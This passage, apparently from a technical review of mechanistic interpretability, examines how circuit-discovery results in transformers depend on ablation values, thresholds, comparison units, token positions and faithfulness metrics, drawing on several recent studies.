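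Changing the label thresholds affects conclusions about groups of heads less than it affects individual labels. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried 25 combinations of model and threshold. In all of them, sink heads were significantly under-represented among the shared heads and previous-token heads were over-represented, though the over-representation was significant in 20.

### Changing the replacement, the threshold or the unit

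In the test with added edges, the edges helped slightly more on the condition they came from than on the others. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the test with other replacement values to see whether this difference reflects real specialisation. Each cell gives the rise in accuracy on the edges' own condition, followed by the rise on the other conditions.

| Model | Counterfactual value | Zero | Average |
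|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 0.304 / 0.282 | 0.127 / 0.127 | 0.401 / 0.386 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.450 / 0.434 | 0.001 / 0.002 | 0.361 / 0.293 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.756 / 0.733 | 0.004 / 0.003 | 0.141 / 0.093 |

They found no advantage under zero ablation and took this as a sign that the original advantage was an artefact of the replacement values. That is reasonable for Pythia-160m, but in the three larger models zero ablation destroyed nearly all performance and left almost nothing to compare. With average values, they found no significant advantage in any model, but the differences in the three largest models were 0.048 to 0.069, larger than the differences of 0.03 or less with counterfactual values. Their evidence therefore fits a small advantage better than no advantage.

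Whether an edge is in the circuit depends heavily on the threshold, so saying that it is means little unless the threshold is given. In Pythia-410m, the control circuit had 3,444 edges at the chosen threshold, 5,949 at the next lower one and 2,073 at the next higher one. All three circuits worked almost equally well across the conditions.

Researchers often test a circuit by keeping every outgoing edge of its heads and MLPs, including edges that the search rejected. Tested this way, the edges common to all conditions gave an accuracy of 0.51 to 0.99 across the five models. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the selected edges, accuracy was between 0.12 and 0.62. Keeping every outgoing edge can show that the circuit contains the right components, but not that its selected edges connect them correctly.

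The choice between comparing heads and comparing edges can also reverse a conclusion. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They knew the proof rules and could vary the wording without changing the task. They compared circuits from an ordinary model with those from a model trained with 75% of its weights forced to zero. The sets of edges overlapped little, in some cases hardly more than random sets. The ten highest-scoring heads overlapped much more, but that overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke ties at random.

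Ties matter because a fixed rule breaks them the same way in both models. Suppose four heads stand out in each model, a different four in each, and the other 124 heads in the layer have equal scores. If the code fills the remaining six places in each top-ten list with the lowest-numbered heads, the two lists could share up to six heads that have nothing to do with the task. If it filled those places at random, the lists would share fewer than one head on average.

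Sheng and Fu's ranking of training conditions by circuit size stayed the same whether they represented a head's query and key jointly or separately. They recommend that researchers specify, for every claim about a circuit, which kind of circuit it concerns and how they extracted and compared it.

### Edges that matter at only some tokens

Most automated searches give an edge one score for the whole text. This can misrepresent an edge like the key edge from 4.11 to 5.5, which should matter mainly at the word after the first "John". Positive and negative effects at different positions can cancel, and an edge with a small effect everywhere can outrank one with a large effect in one place. For example, an effect of 0.1 at each of 15 positions adds up to 1.5, more than a single effect of 0.9.

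Haklay and colleagues tested two ways of combining an edge's effects across positions, using the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small. Allowing effects to cancel across positions changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, and ranking edges by their total effect instead of their largest effect at any position changed 17.5%. Both changes are well above sampling noise, since the top edges differed by only 3.9% and 3.6%, respectively, between subsets of the data.

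Their alternative, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), scores an edge separately at each position. It also scores the links inside a head that carry a key or value from one position to another. For a key, it inserts the counterfactual key, recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only from the head's output onwards. In the example with a lead of 8 points, this gives the right answer for the link from the key to the head's output. But the score for the edge from the sender into that key still relies on a gradient through the flat part of the softmax.

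On the task of completing a range of years, PEAP circuits matched the model as well as ordinary EAP circuits did, but with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Because texts differ in length, position 7 may hold a name in one text and a verb in another. Haklay and colleagues therefore divide each text into labelled spans, such as "subject", and add up the scores within each span. They found that spans chosen by a language model worked about as well as spans chosen by people, but the choice of spans is another decision that can affect the edges.

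Position could also qualify the result about word frequency. ACDC kept or removed each edge at all positions together, so the circuits would not show whether two frequency bands used the same edge at different tokens. A separate check by Bayat Makou and colleagues found a very small but statistically significant difference of this kind.

### Is a task's circuit specific to the task?

A stable circuit could still consist of parts that the model needs for every task. Li and Subramani tested this on six tasks, including addition, the Mary and John task and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of heads and MLP blocks with the highest scores. A task's circuit contains the components selected in at least half of that task's examples. They then set each circuit to zero and measured accuracy on its own task and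 on the others.

| Unit and scoring method | Share of an example's circuit found in the task circuit (median) | Extra accuracy lost from removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

RelP (relevance patching) resembles EAP but replaces the gradient with a different backward signal. The last column compares the loss from removing a task's own circuit with the average loss from removing another task's circuit. Circuits made of whole components recur across examples but are barely specific to their task, while those made of neurons are specific but recur very little. Li and Subramani conclude that neither gives a stable description of how a model does a particular task.

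The circuits depended more on the scoring method than on the task. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Two random selections of 10% would overlap by about 0.05.

These results are more informative about MLP blocks than about attention heads. Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, has 234 components, and only 26 are MLP blocks, but these make up more than nine-tenths of its EAP-IG circuits. Any two sets of 22 blocks drawn from the same 26 must share at least 18, so much of the overlap in that model arises because MLP blocks generally score highly. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, only three of which were heads. One was a sink head, and the other two attended to relevant tokens whatever the task. A comparison limited to heads, or to the edges between them, could give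 a different result.

Some components, however, mattered mainly for one type of task. Removing the components found only in the addition circuit eliminated 95% of the model's accuracy on addition but 25% on the other tasks. Sheng and Fu similarly found components that their model used for proofs combining several rules but not for the corresponding single-rule proofs. Removing these components reduced accuracy on the combined proofs but had little effect on the single-rule ones.

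### Does a better score mean a better circuit?

Circuit searches usually aim for high faithfulness, which means that the circuit's output stays close to the full model's when everything outside the circuit takes replacement values. Geng and colleagues asked whether, of two circuits of equal size, the one with the higher faithfulness score is better. They called a circuit better if it more often gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts, with activations from other prompts as replacements. On the task of completing a range of years, they counted valid completions instead.

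They first altered published circuits by swapping some components or edges for others. On four tasks in pretrained models, the faithfulness score ranked the worse circuit higher in 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs when the replacement activations came from other prompts. For the year task, the rate rose from 4.4% to 53.4% when the activations were replaced with zeros, which is no better than chance. For circuits found by search methods, with replacement activations from other prompts, the rate was 15.9% for EAP, 24.4% for EAP-IG, 20.6% for ACDC and 13.2% for Edge-SP, which learns which edges to keep.

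Many of the errors with natural replacements are small. Among the altered circuits, the median loss from choosing the worse one was 1 percentage point, and the loss reached 5 points in only 333 of 2,879 errors. The test used 100 prompts with three sets of replacements each, so 1 point is about three answers in 300, and some of these errors may be noise. The errors under zero replacement are less likely to be noise, because their median loss was 14 points.

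Geng and colleagues blame the replacement values, which change the inputs to the components that remain in the circuit. A circuit can then score well because it tolerates the altered inputs. To test this, they took 100 pairs that the score had ranked wrongly and restored the full model's values on some of the excluded edges. In 96 pairs, at least one restoration corrected the ranking on both the original and new prompts. But they tried up to 50 restorations per pair, and some might reverse a ranking whether it was right or wrong. Applying the same search to correctly ranked pairs would show how often that happens.

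Agreement with the model's answers is also only one sign of a correct mechanism. The study included ten small models that researchers had trained to use a known circuit. For seven of them, 25 to 30 different EAP-IG circuits averaged 100% agreement, at least as high as the known circuit's, so agreement alone could not single out the known circuit. However, the known circuits include every outgoing edge of their components, so some of their edges may do nothing, and the alternatives may share the edges that matter.

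### One mechanism or an undetermined edge set?

Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that many different edge sets can express a single mechanism. If several edges can do the same job, small differences between samples affect which ones a greedy search picks. As evidence, they cite the successful transfer between samples and the stable core of previous-token and induction heads.

A more sceptical view is that the data do not determine the edge set, and perhaps not the mechanism either. Méloux and colleagues (2025), cited by Bayat Makou and colleagues, listed every valid explanation of very small networks trained on logical functions. They found several error-free circuits for one network, several interpretations of one circuit and several algorithms that matched the same network. On this view, successful transfer shows that two circuits give the same answers, but they may reach them in different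 ways.

Transfer tests can at least detect mechanisms that are clearly separate. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised answer, depending on the first token. In six models, removing attention heads harmed only copying, and removing MLPs harmed only recall. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.211, compared with 0.141 expected from their size, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. Two mechanisms that share most of their heads in a pretrained model would be harder to tell apart.

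Running each search on thousands of texts instead of 64 would test how much of the difference between the Pythia-1.4B circuits comes from sampling noise. If the circuits became more alike, the data would determine more of the edge set than they now appear to, but more data would not resolve the ambiguity if the overlap stayed near 0.4.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found that removing any one of their 75 circuits left the rest of the model with an accuracy of at most 0.44%, so no complete second route existed outside a circuit. There could still be alternatives for parts of the route. A second experiment could test for these by comparing two circuits, A and B, and removing from the full model the edges found only in A, then those found only in B, then both groups together. If neither removal matters alone but the two together do, the model has interchangeable connections. If removing both groups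 changes nothing, the edges were by-products of the search. If removing one group alone does damage, the other circuit omitted something that the model uses.

A third test checks whether the alternative edges carry the same information. Suppose one search selects the key edge from 4.11 to 5.5 and another selects the key edge from 2.2 to 5.5. If counterfactuals that change only the preceding token affect both edges in the same way, that would support a single mechanism in which two heads supply the same information to 5.5. If one edge responded to a different fact about the text, the two circuits would describe different computations, even if they always gave the same answer.
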